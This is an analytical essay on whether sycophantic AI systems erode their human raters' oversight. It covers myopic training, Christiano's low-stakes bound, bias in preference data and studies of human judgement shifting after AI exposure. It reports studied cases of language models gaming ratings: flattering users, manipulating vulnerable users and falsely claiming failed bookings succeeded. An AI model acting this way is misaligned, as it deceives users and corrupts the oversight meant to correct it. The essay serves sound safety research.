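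Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to shorten each step until they can evaluate it accurately. Lindner suggested using the longest step in which a system could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan from which people couldn't recover. A research assistant, for example, might work for an hour between ratings instead of a day. He expected developers to choose the length partly by testing how well their overseers judge work at different timescales.

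Advice about the café seems to meet these conditions easily. A rater can read the whole answer in a minute and check it against what the user said about her savings. But shrinking the step helps most against manipulation that needs a long step, and a compliment needs only a few words. Filan remarked that a sycophantic system doesn't need long to corrupt its oversight. If the company asked its raters to judge advice one sentence at a time, the sentence praising the user's courage would still get its high rating.

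Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, which they classify as single-step reward hacking. They recommend combining MONA with scalable oversight, a family of methods that help overseers judge work they couldn't judge unaided, for instance by having a second AI system point out flaws in the work.

Lindner also called today's RLHF "kind of MONA already". If he is right, chat assistants became sycophantic under roughly the conditions that MONA would impose on more ambitious systems. A developer who adopts MONA has good reason to worry less about long schemes, but needs other safeguards against flattery.

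A commenter on the team's announcement worried that the system might simply learn actions that look good to its judges but achieve nothing. Rohin Shah, the senior researcher on the project, answered with the example of an assistant booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu, after which the sensible next steps are to go back and then click on the booking link. Since the overseer can see what has happened so far, she shouldn't immediately repeat the mistake. Shah expected the assistant to be somewhat inefficient but still book the table.

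His reply works well for lapses of attention, because the next step exposes them. But a rater who likes compliments will make the same mistake with later answers. The conversation about the café also has nothing like the wrong web page to alert her.

### Small errors in approval

Shah had already defended approval in 2020 in his reply to Ngo's essay. He mainly argued that small errors in an ordinary reward can lead to catastrophic behaviour earning a high reward, whereas small errors in approval rarely do. He mentioned a boat in a racing game that learned to circle because this earned more points than finishing the race. A person who approved or disapproved of each action would never have approved of the circling.

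Ngo proposed a harder case, a system that collects berries. He argued that power helps with this, as it does with most aims, so an overseer who approves of actions because they lead to more berries will end up approving of gaining power. Shah answered that the overseer will disapprove when she sees the system trying to take over the world to get berries, and that training will stop it.

Ngo replied that an overseer who watched carefully during ordinary training could notice anything she can notice under myopic training. Shah thought people were better at approving actions than at assigning rewards. He also expected the overseer to be more capable than the system, perhaps because other AI systems would help her. Ngo agreed that much depended on how such help would work.

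Shah's claim is most convincing for catastrophes, where the overseer only has to recognise an outrageous action. It doesn't settle the question of slow drift, where raters who score praise a few points too high repeat that small error thousands of times.

Five years later, Lindner based his defence on what training is likely to produce. When Filan raised Ngo's novelist example, Lindner accepted that a manipulative long-term plan could be the best policy even under myopic approval. But he argued that training changes a system gradually, and each change has to raise the rating immediately. The first steps of a tampering plan tend to look odd, and even an overseer who can't say what is wrong with them will usually prefer a normal-looking alternative, so training doesn't push the system towards the plan.

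Filan tried to construct an exception, which he admitted was unrealistic. In his example, a system that makes chemicals happens to make one that is mildly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The overseer imagines using it, predicts that he would feel pleasantly woozy and approve of it, and so approves of it now. Training then makes the next chemical a little stronger. Lindner had no argument that this couldn't happen in the story, but he attributed the problem to the future reward influencing the present approval.

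The two agreed that approval is likely to go wrong when an overseer foresees a high score but not what is wrong with the method of reaching it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the score gives no credit for it, and one who foresees both the score and the bad method will object. Lindner thought a person who imagines the future for herself was unlikely to foresee the score but miss the problem with the method, though he agreed that a prediction market could produce this combination.

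His argument about gradual training is strong against plans that involve an initial setback. In the camera problem, blocking the view uses up moves before it brings any reward, and a myopic system never makes up that loss. Flattery involves no initial loss, because a slightly warmer answer gets a slightly higher rating the same day. Training therefore readily makes answers warmer, and continues to do so for as long as raters prefer more warmth. Filan's chemical follows this pattern, and it needs a far-fetched story only because the overseer has to imagine the effect, whereas the company's raters feel the effect of a compliment as they read it.

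MONA can limit a system's performance. A system trained this way would probably never have learned AlphaGo's famous move, because human overseers wouldn't have foreseen its value. Such a system can still surpass the people who train it, since judging an idea is often easier than having it. Lindner said he regularly recognises good research proposals he wouldn't have thought of himself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects exactly how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the trained system earns at least as much reward as the expert. In January 2025 they nevertheless advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct.

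### When no single decision matters much

Christiano's 2021 argument is about the total loss when a system makes many decisions and its developer keeps retraining it. The argument does not depend on how well people judge a single step.

Two quantities make his idea of low stakes exact. The first, ρ, is the largest difference in value that a single choice between two outputs can make if the system behaves ideally from then on. The second, k, is the retraining delay, the number of decisions the system makes before the developer can train it on the results of a given one. Their product ρk is roughly the damage that a system can do before retraining takes effect.

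The goal is to keep the system's total loss after T decisions, compared with an ideal system, within O(ρk√T), where the O allows for a fixed multiplier. If the multiplier and ρk are both 1, the total loss can reach 100 after ten thousand decisions and 1,000 after a million. The total can keep growing, but the maximum average loss per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The system makes mistakes most often early on, and retraining gradually reduces them.

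The proof is simplest for k = 1. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of giving output y at decision t and behaving ideally ever after. If yₜ is the system's actual output and yₜ* the ideal one, decision t costs Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ). Now suppose the system has given its actual output at decision t and will behave ideally afterwards. Ideal behaviour from that point begins with the ideal output at decision t + 1, so Uₜ(yₜ) = Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*). When one adds up the costs of all T decisions, the terms in the middle therefore cancel:

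sum of [Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ)] = U₁(y₁*) − U_T(y_T)

The right-hand side is the value of behaving ideally throughout minus the value the system achieved. For example, suppose ideal behaviour throughout is worth 100. The first decision loses 3, leaving 97 if every later decision is ideal, and the second loses 1, leaving 96. The total loss is 4, the sum of the two losses.

The loss over the system's whole life is thus a sum of losses from single decisions, and training can work on these one at a time. Christiano then uses a standard result about learning from a stream of examples. For convex problems, a well-behaved class, a method that adjusts the system slightly after each example keeps the summed loss within a multiple of √T. He points out that training a neural network isn't a convex problem, but he expects a similar bound to hold if the ideal system isn't too hard for training to find. His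 argument for this is informal.

If the bound holds, it also limits the harm from changes in what people ask. During a recession, the company's users might ask about redundancy pay instead of cafés. The assistant would answer badly until the company retrained it on the new questions, but the loss would be small because no single answer matters much.

Christiano's guarantee offers little to a developer who retrains rarely. T decisions can't lose more than ρT in total, so with a multiplier of 1, the bound improves on that limit only once T exceeds k². A developer who retrains every ten decisions reaches that point after 100 decisions. An assistant that gives 40,000 answers between monthly updates would have to give 1.6 billion answers to reach it. The bound describes the worst case, and actual performance could be much better.

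### A constant error

The proof assumes that training uses the exact values of U. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute them, partly because the effects of a decision may take years to appear, so he settles for a system that does as well as the ideal one in expectation. He considers finding a good enough objective the main remaining difficulty, and thinks low stakes let researchers concentrate on it. A later commenter claimed that existing techniques largely solve the low-stakes problem, but this assumes that developers already have a good enough objective.

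If the training signal is the exact value of U, nothing the assistant tells a rater in March can alter the signal in May. But the advice company can train only on its raters' opinions, which can change.

Random mistakes in the ratings are not a serious problem for the argument, which requires only estimates of U that are right on average. Bias is a serious problem. As an illustration, suppose that biased ratings lead the system to settle on answers that each fall short of the ideal by e = 0.02. Suppose also that ρk = 1, perhaps because one decision can cost at most 0.1 and the developer retrains after every ten. With a multiplier of 1, the total loss is then at most about √T + eT:

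| Decisions (T) | Allowance for learning (√T) | Loss from bias (eT) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Bias hardly matters at first. The loss from bias equals the allowance for learning after 2,500 decisions and is twenty times as large after a million. Further retraining on the same kind of ratings doesn't help, because the system already gives the answers its raters prefer.

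However, the loss per answer stays at 0.02 throughout. Oversight itself would decay only if e grew. If the raters' mistakes don't lean in the same direction to begin with, e is close to zero and Christiano's bound holds.

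## Do misleading answers push ratings in the same direction?

Christiano's bound tolerates a lot of random error in the ratings, but even a small constant error eventually adds up to more than it allows. Whether raters' mistakes push in the same direction therefore matters more than how large they are.

Suppose the company's raters compare two equally good answers about the café, one warm and one plain. Fair raters would split evenly, but these raters choose the warm answer 52% of the time. If a vote for the warm answer counts as 1 and a vote for the plain one as 0, the votes average 0.52 instead of the fair value of 0.5, so their average error m is 0.02. Their standard deviation s, which measures how widely single votes scatter, is about 0.5. If the company averages n independent votes, the random part of the error shrinks to s/√n, while m stays the same.

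| Votes (n) | Noise (s/√n) | Bias (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 625 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 40,000 | 0.0025 | 0.02 |

At 100 votes, the noise is two and a half times the bias, so nobody could tell that the raters like warmth. At 10,000 votes, the bias is four times the noise, and a reward model can learn it. Collecting more ratings is the usual remedy for unreliable raters, but here it only makes the company more confident in a wrong number. The mistake doesn't show up in the ratings, because a steady 52% would also appear if warm answers really were slightly better.

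The formula assumes independent votes, but the company's 40,000 monthly comparisons come from only fifty people. If some people like warmth and others dislike it, with a neutral population average and a standard deviation of 0.1, a panel of fifty will typically lean one way or the other by about 0.1/√50, or 0.014, however many votes each member casts. A larger panel would reduce this lean, but not a taste that nearly everyone shares.

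Opposite errors cancel in training only on prompts that the reward model can't distinguish. So if prompts reveal users' politics, users with opposite views can train the reward model to favor answers that agree with whoever is asking, even if their errors average to zero.

### What raters rewarded in existing data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that looked for such a bias in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. The researchers had GPT-4 describe how the answers in 15,000 pairs differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time on pairs it hadn't seen, about as often as a large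 reward model trained on the same data.

With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of winning a comparison by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers also won more often. When a user is wrong, the preferences for agreement and truth conflict, and the result depends on which is stronger in that case. When people chose between a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake and an answer that corrected it, they tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably.

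Wen and colleagues (2024) then studied real annotators and found that RLHF can teach language models to persuade evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right, according to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

Ratings can become too high on average even if raters have no initial bias towards overrating. Suppose raters overrate some answers and underrate others equally often, so that their average error is zero, and that they tend to make the same mistake about the same answer. Training makes highly rated answers more common, and overrated answers are more likely than underrated ones to be among them. After training, raters therefore overrate answers more often than they underrate them.

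A weakness of the HH-RLHF analysis is that a rater who rewards agreement hasn't made a mistake if the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement. They used a language model to judge whether each claim by a user was valid, invalid, contested or of some other kind, and to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 examples, the model's judgement of whether the answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

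They applied the grader to HH-RLHF and two other datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask questions and vote on the answers, which usually come from two different models. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four answers. The gap in the table below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

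| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
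| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When ties are excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was harmless, since it was often strong where the user was right. But on invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured the answer that agreed with the user, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the one that didn't.

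Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter from human feedback because people generally prefer agreement. They think the rating procedure matters, since a person voting for a favourite chatbot may judge differently from an annotator in a study of values. They also cite similar work by Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets.

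These findings are good news for the advice company if it can choose its raters and instructions well, but they are less reassuring about what a model learns from good ratings. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims may learn that agreement in general earns reward, even if agreement was rewarded there for the right reason. The effect of stakes was also inconsistent. As the stakes rose from low to high, the gap in Chatbot Arena grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9, so a company couldn't assume that its raters become stricter when somebody's savings are at risk.

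### Instructions for an AI judge

An overseer can also be an AI system that scores answers against written criteria. A poorly worded criterion then affects every score in the same way, and adding more copies of the system doesn't correct the error.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with twenty values, chosen because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, among them supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring criteria for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model under each set of criteria, and again under criteria that favoured the opposite of each value.

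After 1,000 training steps, models trained for the selected values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained for the opposite values and 37.9% for models trained with a neutral judge. In all twenty pairs, the model trained for the selected value agreed inappropriately more often than the model trained for its opposite. But when the researchers picked twenty values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

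AI judges showed no general preference for flattery in this experiment, and even the selected values had a modest effect on the one small model tested. But an advice service is much more likely to have its judge rate answers for supportiveness than for a randomly chosen value, and supportiveness produced the largest difference, about six points.

### A condition for more sycophancy

Preference training can make a model more or less sycophantic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived a condition that determines which happens.

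Take a prompt x from a user with a false belief, such as the café owner's confidence that four months' rent is plenty. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the reward model's score for the answer. The number β sets how strongly training pushes towards high scores compared with the penalty for straying from the starting model. For weak training, meaning small β,

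change in the share of agreeing answers ≈ β · Cov(A, r).

The covariance, Cov, is taken over the answers the starting model would give. If agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, the covariance is positive and training makes agreement more common. If a share p of the starting answers agree, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the average score gap. With p = 0.5, β = 0.5 and the gap of 0.4 from the café example, agreement rises from 50% to about 55%. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, agreement rises by 0.2 percentage points, because there are few agreeing answers to reinforce.

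Under stronger training, e^(βr) replaces r in the covariance, so the highest-scoring answers count for much more. A few flattering answers with exceptionally high scores can then increase sycophancy even if flattering answers score worse on average.

Shapira and colleagues trace the score gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. Let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer in such a pair. With the standard formula for turning score gaps into odds, the bias on prompt x is

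B(x) = average of ln[P / (1 − P)] over all such pairs.

B(x) is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers have the higher average score if and only if B(x) is above zero. If it fits those choices only roughly, agreeing answers are guaranteed the higher average score only when B(x) is large enough to outweigh the errors.

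Agreement can win most of the votes even when the ratings favor correction in training. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth pair the correction is so clear that 99% of them choose it. Agreement wins 54% of all votes, but the log-odds are about +0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, which makes B(x) about −0.09. Weak training on these ratings would make the assistant slightly more willing to correct the user. A few excellent corrections can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement if the company's system produces such corrections for raters to compare.

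Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using quiz questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The team also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where endorsements scored higher and reduced it on the others.

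Correction scored higher on most prompts, which counts against a universal preference for flattery. But a reward model can score correction higher on most questions and still score agreement higher on others. The test also used trivia with known answers, and raters have less evidence when they judge advice about a career or a marriage. The scores came from reward models, which can introduce errors of their own.

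Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement either because they find it kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistake and so prefer the answer that matches their own belief. The second reason should apply most strongly when people rate answers to their own prompts, and the researchers conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic systems. If so, the company is right to have its raters judge other people's questions, although those raters could still favour agreement because they find it kinder.

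### When a system can recognise the easiest users

Even a very small group of biased raters can matter if the system can tell who they are. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, using another language model that played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. Across four settings, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, wondered whether to try something risky, asked political questions, or wanted to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Each round of training reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth.

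When harmful behaviour could win over all the simulated users, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and theft, agreed with extreme political views, and played down the drawbacks of risky choices. In the booking setting, it learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through, since the user couldn't see the error.

The researchers then made most users in the therapy-like setting resistant. Background notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest properly. In another version, half the users were vulnerable, and the model learned to use the only clue available, a favourite colour that was red for vulnerable users and blue for everyone else.

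Averaging ratings over users gives no protection if the system can tell users apart. Suppose vulnerable users rate harmful encouragement +1 and resistant users rate it −1. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average rating is −0.96, so a system that couldn't distinguish between them would learn never to offer it. But if the system can identify the vulnerable users, it can encourage only them, earning +1 from each and avoiding the −1 from everyone else.

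The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but no version of this filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking one, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The trained models often scored about as well as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

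Williams and colleagues used conversations with only one or two replies from the model. Each conversation began from a different one of about 128,000 prepared openings, so the simulated users carried no beliefs from one conversation to the next. The results show that biased ratings of separate interactions can be enough to produce targeted manipulation, but they provide no evidence about overseers whose judgement changes over time.

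They also can't show how many real people are vulnerable, because the researchers built the vulnerability in. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that paid raters, such as the company's fifty, are harder to exploit than users, because a system usually has no information about them.

An assistant can also adapt its errors to a user without being trained on that user's ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave fourteen language models a short description of a user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 percentage points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini), with an average of seven. Describing someone else instead made little difference. The users were synthetic and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. But if the person described also rates the answer, its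 errors will tend to suit the rater.

### What real users gave a thumbs-up

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for what they call disempowerment potential, a risk that the assistant distorts a user's beliefs, takes over a moral judgement, or makes a personal decision that the user would normally make. A language model classified the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read private messages.

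Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% showed severe potential for the assistant to distort the user's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. The assistant most often put beliefs at risk by validating what the user already thought, and rarely by inventing facts.

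The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its moral judgement in ways that went against their own values, often with signs of regret.

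Users therefore penalise some of this harm, but only if they notice it before they rate the answer. A user who has just heard that her café plan is solid has no reason to regret anything yet.

The comparison can't show that the distorting answers caused the higher ratings. People who seek validation might give more thumbs-up whatever the assistant tells them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. Users also chose whether to leave a rating.

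A separate test by Sharma, McCain and colleagues supports the more optimistic view. They wanted to see how a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would handle 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, so they used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt. Choosing by reward barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The reward model was therefore less biased towards them than the raw thumbs-up data would suggest, although it didn't reliably discourage them either.

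### Raters who pull the other way

Misleading answers are probably least likely to push ratings in the same direction when raters have a reason to dislike flattery. Community Alignment's annotators favoured less agreeable answers by 7.7 points when users made unsupported claims about themselves. An accountant who has seen businesses fail on four months' savings might also prefer a less agreeable answer about the café.

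Such raters could balance the others. Suppose forty of the company's fifty raters choose the warmer of two equally good answers 52% of the time, and the other ten, all accountants, choose it 42% of the time. The panel then chooses it 50% of the time, and m is zero. But the biases cancel only where the two groups vote in those proportions. If the company sends the accountants nothing but business questions, its answers about family and work would keep the full bias towards warmth, and its business answers would become too harsh.

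Experts with no preference would be more dependable, but adding them would only reduce the bias. If half the panel were perfectly fair, m would fall from 0.02 to 0.01, which is still four times the noise after 40,000 independent votes.

Expertise may also protect raters better against false claims than against a pleasant manner. None of the studies above compared experts with ordinary raters on the same flattering answers, so it is unclear whether experts would penalise flattery. Ordinary users may find it hard to correct for flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

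### A test that could settle the direction

The company could measure the bias by changing only the flattery. It would start with a frank answer about a plan that independent reviewers consider unsound, then make a second version with one added sentence that calls the plan solid. Raters would see the two versions in random order. Since the added sentence is false, raters who choose the second version more often than careless clicking would explain are biased towards flattery. The test would also need sound plans, for which the same sentence is true, to check whether raters dislike praise even when it is true.

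The company should repeat this for different kinds of question and have some raters judge answers to their own prompts, which would test the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues. Recording the date and time of each rating would also help, because an average over the whole month could hide errors that arise when a rater's state shifts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for such errors.

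To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.02 at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 4,900 independent votes for each kind of question, so its 40,000 monthly comparisons would cover eight kinds. A larger and more varied panel would help only if raters' individual leans scattered around zero.

Fifty people are enough to measure the bias of this panel, whose ratings train the assistant, but too few to show that raters in general share it. If individual tastes vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, detecting a general bias of 0.02 would take about two hundred raters, even with unlimited votes from each.

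## Do overseers carry the effect into later interactions?

If raters favor warm answers 52% of the time and that rate doesn't change, the error is constant. Oversight decays only if the rate rises, which requires an answer in one interaction to still affect the rater in the next.

### A model of drift

Let x be the shift in a rater's standards, in points on a ten-point rating scale, and suppose that every interaction pushes it by the same small amount d. If the shift has persistence r, then

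next shift = r × present shift + d.

The shift stops growing when the amount that fades between interactions, (1 − r)x, equals the push. For any r below 1, this happens at x = d/(1 − r). The table assumes d = 0.002 and a rater who starts with no shift. All the figures are illustrative.

| Persistence (r) | After 10 interactions | After 100 | After 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
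| 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 | none |

If each shift in the rater's generosity persists fully into later interactions (r = 1), a thousand answers that each make her 0.002 points more generous add up to a shift of 2 points. If only 90% of the shift carries over from one interaction to the next (r = 0.9), the same answers never move her by more than 0.02 points in total.

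A persistence of 0.99 is lower than it looks because raters work fast. Someone who makes forty comparisons a day would keep two thirds of a shift after one day and almost none after a month of 800 comparisons. For half of it to remain after the month, r would have to be about 0.9991, and the limit would then be 2.3 points. Even with this forgetting, raters at r = 0.99 would stay 0.2 points above their original standard for as long as the flattery continued. They would recover within a couple of weeks if it stopped.

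### Judgements that shift with exposure

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgement changes after repeated contact with a biased AI, using tasks much simpler than rating advice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed participants sets of twelve faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder. The researchers had trained an image-recognition program on slightly biased human answers, and it called 65% of the sets sad. Fifty new participants then judged 300 sets each. For each set, they answered, saw the program's answer, and could then change their own.

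Before using the program, these participants called 49.9% of sets sad. During the 300 trials, their first answers averaged 56.3%, an increase of 0.84 standard deviations. This rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They couldn't have been copying the program, because they gave these answers before seeing its answers for the same faces.

Fifty people in a control group saw the answers of other humans, who had a weaker lean, and the group's judgement didn't drift. Participants also drifted less when Glickman and Sharot told them that the program was a person, with the share of sad answers reaching only 55.3% in the last block. The company's raters know that they are reading an AI's answers, so they don't have this protection.

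A second task suggests that people take on only part of an AI's error. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated it by 25 points. Across 120 participants, the average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. In a follow-up with 50 people who worked only with the biased algorithm, the overestimate grew by about a point per block and reached 5.0. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate over time. Repeated exposure can therefore improve overseers as well as corrupt them, and a company whose assistant is mostly right should expect some of both.

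Participants saw the AI's answers right up to the last trial, so the experiments show a shift building up but not how much of it would remain after a break.

### After the AI is switched off

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, came closer to measuring persistence. They asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether images of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI labelled each image correctly, except for one kind with a 60 to 40 majority, which it always labelled wrongly. Most people could see the right answer without help. After 60 images, participants continued without the AI.

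In an experiment with 199 people, participants assisted by an AI misjudged 35% of the images on which it was wrong. After the AI was removed, they still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% among people who had never had it. They also tended to sort new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of the AI's error. In another experiment, with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the AI was removed, even though four in five participants reported noticing that it made mistakes.

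In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), the same researchers repeated the test with 243 people and told some of them beforehand that AI systems can make errors. Subtracting the error rate of unassisted people gives a rough estimate of how much of the AI's influence remained.

| Experiment | Extra errors with the AI | Extra errors afterwards | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
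| 2023, 199 people | 29 points | 13 points | 45% |
| 2023, 197 people | 30 points | 26 points | 87% |
| 2026, no warning | 31 points | 18 points | 58% |
| 2026, with warning | 28 points | 9 points | 32% |

These shares probably understate how well a real change in judgement persists, because some people must have simply copied the label on the screen and had no new belief to carry forward. But the gap between the two phases was very short. The whole session in 2026 took about thirteen minutes, so nobody knows how much of the effect would have remained the next morning, let alone two months later.

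The warning's benefit is less clear than the table suggests. Once the AI was off, the warned participants no longer differed reliably from people who had never seen it, but they didn't differ reliably from the unwarned participants either. While the AI was on, they followed its wrong labels almost as often as everyone else.

### One conversation and three weeks of them

Studies of sycophantic chatbots are closer to the company's problem than work with tissue images, which have right answers and don't flatter anyone, though most of these studies cover a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds, and the chatbot either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. Those whose behaviour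 it endorsed were more convinced afterwards that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes similar work by Rathje and colleagues, in which brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

One conversation can have a large effect if persuasion is its purpose. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human persuaders argued for policies in conversations with members of the public. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI systems shifted agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated, while elite competitive debaters shifted it by 8.3.

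That is an upper estimate for d, and probably a very generous one. The AI was instructed to persuade, the researchers measured attitudes straight after the conversation, and much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human typing speed and replies of about 51 words, down from nearly 300, its effect fell by 4.2 points. The raters' café answers are short and contain perhaps one sentence of praise. Shifts as large as 13 points also couldn't keep adding up, because a person who already agrees has little room left to move.

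The best evidence on repeated exposure to flattery is a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, usually ones where they were considering something unwise.

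By the end of the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot, relative to friends and family. Both effects were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. The trial found no effect on intellectual humility or on how people rated themselves against the average person. Certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks, and was no higher with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one.

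The change in advice-seeking appeared early and then held steady, which counts against simple addition. If twelve pushes had added up with nearly perfect persistence, the effects should have been several times larger in the third week than in the first. A persistence of about one half between conversations would produce the observed pattern, because the shift would reach 94% of its limit by the fourth conversation, at the end of the first week. This value of r is only a guess, since people may also have formed an opinion of the chatbot in the first session and stuck to it.

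People's sense that the chatbot understood them did keep rising over the weeks, and it rose faster with the sycophantic version. Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after every conversation, so the change was in the people and not in what the chatbot knew about them. It resembles the shift imagined for the company's raters, who come to find plain answers cold, although the trial didn't measure how people would have rated a frank answer from someone else. The final surveys came at the end of the three weeks, so they can't show how quickly the effects would fade.

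### A flatterer with no plan

The trial may have found little accumulation because it varied the topic from session to session. The effect could accumulate over repeated conversations about one belief, and a mathematical model gives a reason to expect this. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether flattery could mislead a perfectly rational person, one who updates her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require.

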